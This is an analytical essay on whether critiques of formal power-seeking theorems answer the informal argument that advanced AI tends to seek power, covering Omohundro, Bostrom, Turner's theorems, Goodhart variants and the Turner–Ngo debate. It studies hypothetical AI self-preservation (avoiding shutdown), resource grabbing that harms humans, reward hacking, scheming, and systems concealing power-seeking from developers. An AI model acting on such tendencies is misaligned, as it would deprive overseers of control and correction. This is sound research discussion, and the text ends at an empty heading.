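# When refuting a formalization is taken to refute the AI risk argument behind it

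## The worries, their theorems and the disputed inference

Some of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous were first made in words, in talks and philosophy papers, and only later in mathematics. The informal argument is the original verbal case. Its formalization is the mathematical model, with a theorem, later built to capture it. Critics have objected that AI systems, as companies actually train them, do not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. This objection is often correct. Some readers conclude from it that the original worry no longer stands, and others dispute that inference.

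The main cases concern two worries. The first is that capable AI systems will tend to seek power. The second is that a system that strongly optimizes for a measurable target will reach it without doing what people wanted.

### Power-seeking in words

The standard example of the power-seeking worry is a chess-playing robot, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used in a conference lecture in March 2008. Omohundro pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a robot plays no more games once someone switches it off, so by its own values it should act to prevent that. It should also gather more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in doing so. It should resist changes to its goal too, since a robot that no longer values chess will play less of it. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind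 the lecture, calls these tendencies "drives" and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro was therefore making a claim about defaults, and telling designers what they would have to work against.

The reasoning is short enough that Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states each drive in a single conditional sentence about chess. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, but that adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, which will not protect itself. He also welcomed an early formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a start on the rigorous science he thought the subject needed.

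The lecture also contains a longer version of the argument, which relies on more premises. Under the expected utility theorem from economics, an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximized some consistent measure of how desirable outcomes are. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such faults, and in the limit would behave like the rational agent of economic theory. So the informal argument already contained an idealization in its claim about where self-improvement leads.

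The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis says that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He found the word "drive" unhelpful, because people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their goals, and nobody would say they have a drive to file. He also required less consistency of his agents than Omohundro did, noting that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker may have no good reason to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs.

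Bostrom hedged the thesis a good deal. He wrote that agents would care about their own survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions, and that an agent might find extra resources not worth acquiring if it lacked technology that made them easy to get or had rivals of similar strength. He still closed by warning that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that yields the most decimals, but would turn on them once it expected more from destroying the human species.

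How much a critic has refuted depends on how much one takes the thesis to claim. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and one of the more careful critics of the power-seeking argument, has sorted this out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguished three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: there are several things that would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
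- Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He hopes his employer will keep paying him every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Bostrom moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with only the word "implying". The case for catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad is surely right that this is by far the hardest of the three to show. His bank example does not apply to the pi calculator, which by stipulation cares only about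 pi, but it does show that someone has to argue that developers are likely to end up with a system whose other values are that weak.

### Goodhart's law in words

The other worry is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control things. For example, test scores are a fair guide to what pupils have learned as long as little depends on them. If teachers are paid by the scores, some will drill pupils in test technique, and the scores will rise but become a worse guide to learning. A measurable score that someone optimizes in place of what they want is called a proxy.

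This can happen in more than one way, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four:

- Regressional: choosing for a high proxy also chooses for the error in it, so the top scorers on a test are partly the lucky ones.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the world may differ from the ordinary range in which proxy and goal went together, so a perfect score may be the mark of a pupil who does nothing except practise old papers.
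- Causal: whoever is using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as a head teacher would by simply altering the marks.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy, as when a teacher whose bonus depends on the marks does the altering.

The regressional variant has the simplest mathematics, in which the proxy is the goal plus random noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a pupil who scores 3 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1.5 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard such a shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly mild, since a pupil 6 points above average on the proxy is still, on average, 3 points above average on the goal. The frightening cases, where more pressure on the proxy makes the goal worse, require further assumptions.

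The concern with AI is that training puts far more pressure on a proxy than any school system could. Thorstad recounts an experiment with a simulated agent whose reward was higher when fewer unwatered tomatoes were visible. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody originally stated Goodhart's law and its relatives formally, so their own categories do not match what the originators discussed. This caution applies to every theorem in this area, and a theorem about one of their four variants leaves the other three unaffected.

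### Rewards, policies and the optimal agent

Many of these theorems use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The basic model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule for what happens next, which depends only on the present state and the action the agent takes. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value from a starting state is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

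V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the next state, and so on. If outcomes are random, the value is the average of this sum over the possible outcomes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Omohundro's robot can be modelled with two states, playing and off. It gets a reward of 1 for every step in the playing state and 0 for every step in the off state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. While playing, it can carry on or accept permanent shutdown. Carrying on forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while accepting shutdown immediately is worth 1, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If the reward for being off is 2 instead, accepting shutdown immediately is worth 1 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 19, so the optimal policy accepts it. Whether the optimal policy avoids shutdown therefore depends on the rewards. A power-seeking theorem has to describe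 what holds across many reward functions, and the best-known one, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, does this.

Nobody computes an optimal policy for a modern AI model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in small steps that improve its score, until the developers stop. The resulting policy did well enough in the situations that came up during training, but a better one may well exist. The system also does not necessarily aim at the reward. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, drew on a common distinction between external optimization, of the function that training rewards, and internal optimization, of whatever functions the system itself has learned to optimize, if any.

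How wide the gap is in practice is disputed. Turner himself later criticized several arguments for existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) in his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). In the discussion beneath it, one participant brought up AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible moves. The participant argued that with enough search, its play converges on what the true reward favours. The reply was that a program which searches using learned judgements about positions need not be aiming at the reward itself. "Trained systems are not optimal" is therefore safe as a literal statement, but less safe as a guide to how any particular system will behave.

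### The inference

Written out, the disputed inference has four lines.

1. If assumptions A hold, then C follows. (This is the theorem.)
2. A is true, or near enough, of real AI systems, and C in the model corresponds to the feared behaviour in the world. (This is the bridge claim.)
3. A is false of trained systems.
4. Therefore the worry is answered.

For power-seeking, A includes the assumption that the system follows an optimal policy, and C is roughly that under most reward functions such a policy keeps its options open and so avoids shutdown. Line 1 is mathematics, and critics mostly don't dispute it. People who talk about refuting one of these theorems usually mean refuting the bridge claim, which nobody proved. Line 3 contradicts one half of that claim. A critic can also dispute the other half, as Thorstad does when he objects that "power" in Turner's model is only a good position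 from which to achieve one's goals, and that an agent might want such a position to save the whales.

The reasoning is fine up to line 3, but the step to line 4 is invalid. It has the form "if A then C; not A; so not C", which logicians call denying the antecedent. The conclusion doesn't follow because C may be true for a reason unrelated to A. Godden and Walton (2004), in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy*, work through a stock example: if capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified; it does not deter murder; so it is not justified. Someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion.

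In the same way, a trained system might avoid shutdown just because it is competent at pursuing some goal, without being optimal at anything. The short version of the chess argument required only that competence. A commenter under Turner's essay went further and argued that it is odd to take comfort in imperfect training. If a design would be unsafe even with perfect learning, relying on flaws in the learning to make it safe is like hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations of its orbit leave out some errors. The comparison works only for systems that remain highly capable despite the flaws, as the commenter specified.

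Lines 1 to 3 do support a more modest conclusion. Godden and Walton treat an argument as a dialogue between a proponent, who has a claim C to establish, and a respondent. The proponent offers A, and "if A then C", in support of C. A respondent who accepts the conditional and rejects A has legitimately shown that C does not follow on the grounds offered. This does not settle whether C is true, but it returns the burden of proof to the proponent, who may defend A, find other grounds for C, or give up the claim. Defenders of the power-seeking worry have other grounds to offer, good or bad, because Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 made the informal argument before the 2021 theorem existed.

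A critic who seems to be denying the antecedent may be relying on an unstated premise, "and only if A", which would make the argument valid. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, agree that many apparent cases of the fallacy are valid arguments when read properly. They still find real cases, including one by Bertrand Russell, who answered the claim that unbelievers behave badly by pointing to Henry VIII, a believer who also behaved badly. For power-seeking, the missing premise would be that only systems with optimal policies would seek power. A critic may believe this, but it needs its own argument, and line 3 does not supply one. Claiming only that the conclusion is probable does not remove the need for an extra premise. Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, considered recent attempts to defend the pattern as sensible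 probabilistic reasoning and found that the premises still do not license the conclusion without additional assumptions.

### Three conclusions of different strength

A critic who has established line 3 can draw any of three conclusions. *Support withdrawn* means that the theorem no longer counts as a reason for the worry, though the worry keeps any other support it has. *Belief lowered* means that the feared outcome is less likely than one previously thought. *Worry answered* means that the outcome no longer calls for concern. Godden and Walton's analysis justifies only the first conclusion. To reach the second, the critic also has to know how much of the belief rested on the theorem, and has to work out separately how far the belief should change. To reach the third, the critic has to deal with every other serious ground for the worry, including the informal argument.

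Careful critics often only withdraw support for a worry or lower belief in it, and a loose summary can easily overstate their conclusions, so the exact wording matters. In 2024 Thorstad wrote that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit "has not been adequately supported by recent power-seeking theorems". The 2026 paper challenges a leading informal argument as well as the theorems, and concludes, "at the very least", that "these leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Both sentences withdraw support. Towards the end of the later paper, Thorstad goes a little further and suggests that doubts "about the likelihood of those speculative future threats" may make work on problems such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive. This lowers belief in the worry but is still some way from answering it.

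Turner's essay moves between the same two conclusions. Part of it is about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Turner attacks a counting argument, which holds that scheming is likely because more of the possible models scheme than do not. Turner wrote that this attack "just dismantles a common support for the claim", but elsewhere in the essay made the stronger statement that without the counting argument "the probability of scheming plummets substantially". One commenter asked where the low probability was supposed to come from. Another agreed that bigger networks with the usual pretraining and a light round of training on human feedback would probably not produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1% and called that "hardly hugely reassuring".

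## Reading the theorem: what the power-seeking result proves

Most disputes about power-seeking theorems trace back to one paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which tried to clear up a disagreement among AI researchers. Some expected capable agents to seek power whatever goals people gave them. Others (the paper cites Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, among others) suspected that this fear came from imagining machines as people. The paper proves that, in a certain kind of model, optimal policies tend to seek power because of how the environment is laid out, even without any humanlike instincts. The mathematics is sound, but the result is much narrower than the title suggests.

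### A choice with three endings

A small example shows most of the idea. An agent can shut down, which leads to a final state called Off, or continue, which lets it choose between two other final states, A and B. Final states last forever, and the agent cares only about which one it ends up in. Three different rewards, say 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the three final states in six possible orders.

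| Off | A | B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | continue, then A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | continue, then A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | continue, then B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | continue, then B |

Four of the six assignments favour continuing. Only the order of the rewards matters, so 1,000, 5 and 0 would give the same count. If an assignment gives Off the top reward, swapping that reward with A's gives one assignment that favours continuing, and swapping it with B's gives another. So two assignments favour continuing for every one that favours shutdown.

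With n final states beyond shutdown, Off gets the top reward in one assignment out of every n + 1, and the share that favours continuing is n/(n + 1). That is 90% for nine other final states and 99% for ninety-nine. Turner proved a general version in a follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. Roughly, if one set of options contains n separate copies of another, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements of any reward function. He concluded that in a world with trillions of things to do while alive, and few to do while dead, nearly every rearrangement makes survival optimal. (In May 2023 he put a note at the top calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".)

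This fraction is a share of the possible reward assignments. It would be the probability that a real system avoids shutdown only if developers assigned rewards at random. When a commenter raised the assumption that every state is equally likely to be valuable, Turner replied that he was making no claim about which variants people would actually specify.

### The formula for power

The paper needs a definition of power before it can say that anyone seeks it. Turner and colleagues start from a view they find in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their version in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

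POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount rate, and V\*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy that starts from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and cannot change that. E is an average over many reward functions drawn from a chosen probability distribution, so the formula measures how well placed the agent is for goals in general rather than for one goal.

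The factor (1 − γ)/γ only rescales POWER. Future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), a sum that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the weighted total into a weighted average, so POWER stays within the range of a single reward.

In the three-ending example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At Off the agent will receive Off's reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one random draw, 1/2. At the fork the agent can take the better of A and B, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. The fork therefore has more POWER than Off, and continuing seeks more POWER than shutting down. (The 2/3 matches the four assignments out of six for a reason: the chance that Off's draw falls below the better of the other two equals the average size of that better draw.)

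However, an action that leads to more POWER is not always the better choice. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend an extra step upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade adds a little power but wastes time for almost every destination. An appendix to the paper gives a small environment in which the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability only 1/3. So "optimal policies tend to seek power" is not true by definition, and the authors had to find conditions under which it holds.

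### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions one averages over. Off has the most POWER of any state if the distribution puts all the reward on it. A sceptic could therefore say that the whole result comes from a convenient choice of distribution.

The paper answers this by counting rearrangements, as in the table. It takes any reward function and forms every variant that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. These variants make up the function's orbit. A statement such as "continuing is better than shutting down" holds for most reward functions, in the paper's sense, if in every orbit at least as many variants strictly favour continuing as strictly favour shutdown. The paper compares this to a vote in which each variant has one ballot. It counts rearranged distributions in the same way to answer the sceptic.

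This is a weak sense of "most", because a tied vote is enough. The 2021 paper also proves that the reverse statement fails when one side has strictly more options, so at least one orbit has a real majority. The figure n/(n + 1) is from the follow-up post, and the 2021 paper guarantees only that power-seeking at least ties the vote.

Counting every variant equally is also a choice. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others. Its discussion section adds that designers usually try to write a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives.

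### Copies, and the two main results

The general theorem compares sets of futures rather than one final state with two. Each action's set contains every pattern of visits to states that the agent could produce after taking that action, with later visits discounted. One action's set contains a copy of another's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger.

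The proof uses the same exchange as the table. If a reward function makes the smaller side strictly better, exchanging the rewards of the paired states makes the larger side strictly better. This is because the larger side can now collect everything the smaller side could before, and the smaller side can get at most what the larger side could before. The exchange turns different reward functions into different variants, so the larger side is strictly better under at least as many variants as the smaller side is.

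The first main result applies this to single actions. If the futures after action a contain a copy of the futures after action b, then for most reward functions a is at least as likely to be optimal as b, and a leads to at least as much POWER. This holds at every discount rate. The part about optimality requires that the agent cannot reach the same regions by some third action, and the part about POWER requires that it cannot return to its starting point after taking b. In the interview, Turner gave the example of someone with errands to run who can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. Whatever the person could do after ending the friendship, they could also do after asking for a lift. Seeking POWER in this sense can be good behaviour. For example, the paper applies the result to a robot in a room with a vase, and suggests that optimal policies tend not to break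 the vase straight away, because that would remove options.

But the copy has to be exact, and even the three-ending example fails this test. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state at the next step, while an agent that continues passes through the fork first, and no relabeling can remove that extra step.

The second main result avoids this problem because it concerns agents that maximize their average reward per step over an endless future, the case written as γ = 1. For such an agent, only the states it keeps visiting in the long run matter. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the remaining outcomes share no states with either set. Then for most reward functions, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. It follows that these agents tend not to end up in any particular resting state if others are available.

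The result about shutdown requires one further step. A robot that tends not to stay forever in the middle of a room may still roll through it. But no agent can pass through a state that has no exit, so an agent that tends to end up somewhere other than Off must tend to avoid Off altogether. Thorstad, restating the theorem for philosophers, kept the first result and left out the second to spare them the mathematics. That is reasonable for his purposes, but the paper's claim about shutdown comes from the second result.

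The paper illustrates the theorem with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but not its scoring. A player about to be caught by a ghost can reach one final screen by dying now, or thousands of other long-run outcomes by staying alive, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked what happens if every game ends on the same "game over" screen. Turner conceded that the tendency to survive can then disappear. The paper's version works because its final screen shows the board as it was when the player died, which makes every death a different state. Turner also agreed with Filan that perfectly far-sighted agents are a bad model in the single-screen case, and suggested looking at agents that discount the future very slightly.

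The result therefore depends on how finely the model divides the final states. If the three-ending example counted Off with a red light and Off with a green light as separate final states, and let the agent choose between them, the vote would be tied. Turner said that when he told people in the field that the tendency fails under some narrow conditions, a few became suspicious of his model rather than the informal argument, because they had thought the thesis was true.

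### The full list of assumptions

Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a real system has to defend each of these.

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action.
- The agent can see the whole state at every moment. A robot with one camera cannot, and neither can a chatbot that has to guess who is typing.
- The agent follows an optimal policy. In his follow-up post Turner said that he could relax this to nearly optimal policies, but that the permitted shortfall might be extremely small.
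- The environment has the required symmetry, so that one set of futures contains an exact copy of the other. Turner expects environments that almost have it to behave in almost the same way, but the paper leaves this to future work.
- Rewards attach to states, anyone may rearrange them freely, and every rearrangement counts equally.
- For the conclusion about shutdown, the agent maximizes long-run average reward, and shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

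The fifth assumption, that rewards attach to states, matters more than it may seem, because the theorem needs some restriction on what goals can be about. People who write reward functions usually base them on a few features, such as distance travelled or points scored. Scrambling such a reward across all the states often produces one that isn't a function of distance or points at all, and that perhaps nobody could write down in practice. Turner listed this among his own caveats. He also told Filan about a case in which the tendency to seek power disappears completely. If rewards may depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations, and nothing in the environment is random, then in every situation exactly as many reward functions favour going left as going right. The tendency returns strongly once rewards depend only on what the agent observes.

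The authors address the optimality assumption in another appendix. They note that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. They then describe an environment with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. Going left leads to two final states, each reached by half the actions. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action. Going right therefore gives an optimal agent more power, but an agent that learns by trying things will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it has more power if it goes left. The authors define a version of POWER that depends on the best policy the agent knows about, but they do not extend their main theorems to it. The example shows that dropping optimality can change which option counts as seeking power, as well as how strong the tendency is.

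### Where proof ends and conjecture begins

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under these assumptions, optimal policies tend to keep options open and, if they maximize average reward, tend to avoid shutdown. The passage that worries people most is in the discussion section, which says that average-reward agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. It also conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

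"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" itself calls this a conjecture, and there are two gaps between it and what the paper proves. The first is technical: the shutdown result covers only γ = 1. The paper shows that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at 1 also does so just below it, but it leaves the corresponding step for optimality to later work. The second gap is much wider, because nothing in the model is marked as a resource and no other agent in it has goals that could be frustrated. The paper says outright that it lacks a formal account of whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Thorstad correctly points out that it offers no extended argument for the conjecture.

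The paper also states its bridge claim openly. It calls optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents, and the authors say they expect later work to carry the theory over to learned policies, because reinforcement learning research tries to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. Their conclusion includes a caution that both sides of the later dispute could have quoted more often: "Our results do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." Turner was blunter in the AXRP interview, released in September 2021. He said that the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk, because it assumes optimality and full observability. He thought that his unpublished work since then pointed to something more general about agents that choose actions for their outcomes.

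### An earlier theorem about resources

An older model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), does include resources. It divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent scores each region's final condition, adds up the scores, and picks a strategy with the highest possible total. It is indifferent to a region if its score is the same whatever happens there.

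Their central theorem concerns a region of this kind, which could be the one where people live. If the agent can extract resources there without any lasting loss, and could use them to do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. A further theorem reaches the same conclusion for an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose there.

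They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it places no value on one region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it does value the region, it still sets nearly every bit there to 1 or burns it. In both cases, any inhabitants who wanted a different pattern of bits would lose it.

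Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. This is fair, because their model assumes a valuable stock of resources and an agent indifferent to its neighbours, which is already close to the conclusion. Turner and colleagues assume neither, which makes their theorem more surprising but leaves them with only a conjecture about resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume an optimal agent, though they acknowledge that literally maximizing expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment. They say their model cannot show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave like the optimal one. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its destruction only by a makeshift rule, such as removing all its useful actions once some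 region enters a certain state. Still, Turner wrote in *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* that he was surprised to see the thesis proved even in a toy model, and that the proof made him slightly more worried about existential risk from AI.

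## Sorting the objections by what they hit

An objection can refute an argument without refuting its conclusion. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos supplied terms for this that suit the power-seeking dispute. The work is a conversation in an imaginary classroom about a formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

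The teacher offers a proof that V − E + F = 2. He treats the solid as a rubber shell, cuts out one face, stretches the rest flat, and draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. He then removes the triangles one by one. He claims that each removal also takes away either one edge, or two edges and a corner, so V − E + F never changes. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1, and adding back the face cut out at the start gives 2. A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle takes away no edge or corner. That step of the proof is therefore false, even for a cube, yet the cube still obeys the formula.

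Lakatos calls an example that breaks a step of a proof a local counterexample, and one that breaks the conclusion a global counterexample. The triangle in the middle is local but not global. Another pupil produces a global counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its inside. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that in his account something rather like the "refuted" thesis often survives.

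Applying the distinction to the 2021 theorem means treating the whole case for the worry as the proof, with the theorem as one step and the two halves of the bridge claim as the others. Objections are harder to sort here than in geometry. Anyone can count the corners of a cube and confirm that the formula still holds, but nobody can inspect a superintelligent agent in the same way, so showing that the conclusion still holds takes a separate argument. The formula was also about all solids, so one exception refuted it, whereas a claim about what agents tend to do can be true despite many exceptions.

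### Optimal policies

In an online discussion with Turner, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the optimality assumption, saying that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. His example was the optimal policy for a human being, meaning the best arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants. People with those neurons would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help predict how actual people behave. He also said he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the computer game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

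Turner replied that researchers often use training algorithms that provably reach an optimal policy eventually, though he admitted in a footnote that the proofs cover only simple methods that nobody uses for real work. He also thought that anyone whose safety proposal fails at the optimum, but supposedly works for realistic training, should have a strong explanation of why. He compared his theory to the physicist's spherical cow, arguing that it is better to start with a sphere and then ask which features of real cows matter than to refuse to think about spherical cows.

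Ngo answered that some simplified models are useful and others mislead the people who study them. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet rather than a skill, and said the two look alike only in very simple cases. In his version of the spherical cow joke, Turner could make the cow a sphere only by giving it infinite weight, so the model that seemed to predict the cow would roll downhill actually predicted that it would swallow the hill.

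Turner's best reply was to separate good uses of the theory from bad ones. Suppose the laws of physics turn anyone who performs some absurdly convoluted series of actions into a god. An optimal agent would perform it at once, but it would be silly to expect a real agent to do so. Now suppose that shutdown is a single final state. People can already see that most goals are better served by avoiding it, so a superintelligent system can see it too. Similarly, Turner had no idea how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he confidently predicted that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves.

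This is a good reply, but it now assumes only an agent clever enough to notice what Turner noticed rather than an optimal one, so it is more or less the chess-robot argument again. The failure of optimality is therefore a local counterexample. It shows that the theorem doesn't apply to trained systems, but the informal argument doesn't depend on the theorem.

Ngo also objected that the goals agents learn may be very different from the reward functions used to train them. Suppose, he said, that neural networks are very good at producing agents that follow rules and very bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without developing any instrumental goals. Turner rightly called this a good point but a different concern from Ngo's original one. If the hypothetical is true, the informal argument fails along with the theorem, because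 that argument assumes the chess robot cares about future games and plans for them. The objection is therefore a candidate for a global counterexample, but whether it is one depends on what training actually produces.

Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that he had been "very wrong to disagree" about optimal policies, and that not listening to Ngo was "a serious error" that had made his work much less useful. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that trained systems can't be expected to want it. A robot rewarded for winning at chess might end up caring about something else that usually went along with winning. This is a bigger problem for the theorem than imperfect training, because even a system with a perfect score might not be pursuing the reward.

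He did not reject the mathematics, however. According to the same note, the theorems are still interesting for understanding goals that a system represents internally and plans with. This reading replaces one bridge claim with another, because the reward functions now stand for the system's own goals, and someone has to show that trained systems have such goals.

Ngo also kept the worry. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, introduces power-seeking with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and cites the 2021 theorem as a formal statement of instrumental convergence. It adds that seeking power often leads to useful results that earn reward, so in practice developers who punish it whenever they see it may end up rewarding systems that do it discreetly. None of this requires an optimal policy,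 and Ngo evidently did not think that rejecting optimal policies answered the worry.

### A ghost that moves at random

The theorem also requires a symmetry in the environment, and a commenter on one of Turner's posts found a case where that symmetry fails. The commenter changed one detail of the Pac-Man example from Turner and colleagues so that at least one ghost always moves at random.

A player who dies now knows exactly which screen the game will stop on, but for a player who lives, every strategy leads to a spread of possible final screens, because each screen shows where the ghosts ended up. Relabeling can exchange one certain outcome for another, but it cannot turn a certain outcome into a spread. The futures after living therefore contain no copy of the future after dying, and the theorem no longer applies. The paper partly acknowledges this in its discussion section, which mentions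 that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy.

Randomness reduces the share of goals for which staying on is better, but a small calculation shows that it can still be a majority. Suppose the agent can either shut down or continue to a choice between A and B, and every final state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If A and B are final states, continuing is better with probability 2/3. If each is instead a coin flip between two final states of its own, the probability falls to 37/60, or about 62%, because the average of two rewards is less likely to be very high than a single reward is. If the agent can choose among ten options, the probability is about 81% with coin flips and 10/11, or about 91%, without them.

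The theorem's stricter conclusion, that no reward function has more rearrangements favouring shutdown than continuing, does fail here. Suppose the five final states have rewards of −100, −100, 1, 3 and 4. Of the 60 possible arrangements, 32 favour shutdown and 28 favour continuing. Continuing now risks two very bad outcomes, so a safe ending looks attractive.

None of this weakens the informal claim much. A player must be alive to influence how the game ends, and anyone who has played Pac-Man can see that without a theorem. This makes the random ghost the clearest local counterexample in the dispute. A critic could correctly report that the theorem's condition fails in Pac-Man with random ghosts, but a reader would be badly wrong to conclude from this that players there have no reason to avoid dying.

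The same commenter also gave an example that comes closer to challenging the conclusion. A car is on a one-way street with four places to stop, the last of which counts as shutdown. If each place is equally likely to be the best one, a car at the first place should drive on in three cases out of four, even though driving on gives up options. Turner agreed that acting optimally can differ from seeking POWER in this environment, but pointed out that the car still tends not to end up at the last stop, which it does in one case out of four. The example refutes "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" if the title is taken to cover all environments, but it doesn't help show that agents will accept being switched off.

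The commenter complained more broadly that the paper gave no reasonably simple description of the environments it covers. Turner agreed that the explanation could be cleaner. He was less patient with the question of why those environments were worth proving things about, which he compared to asking why he had bought a hammer he now used regularly.

### Shuffled rewards

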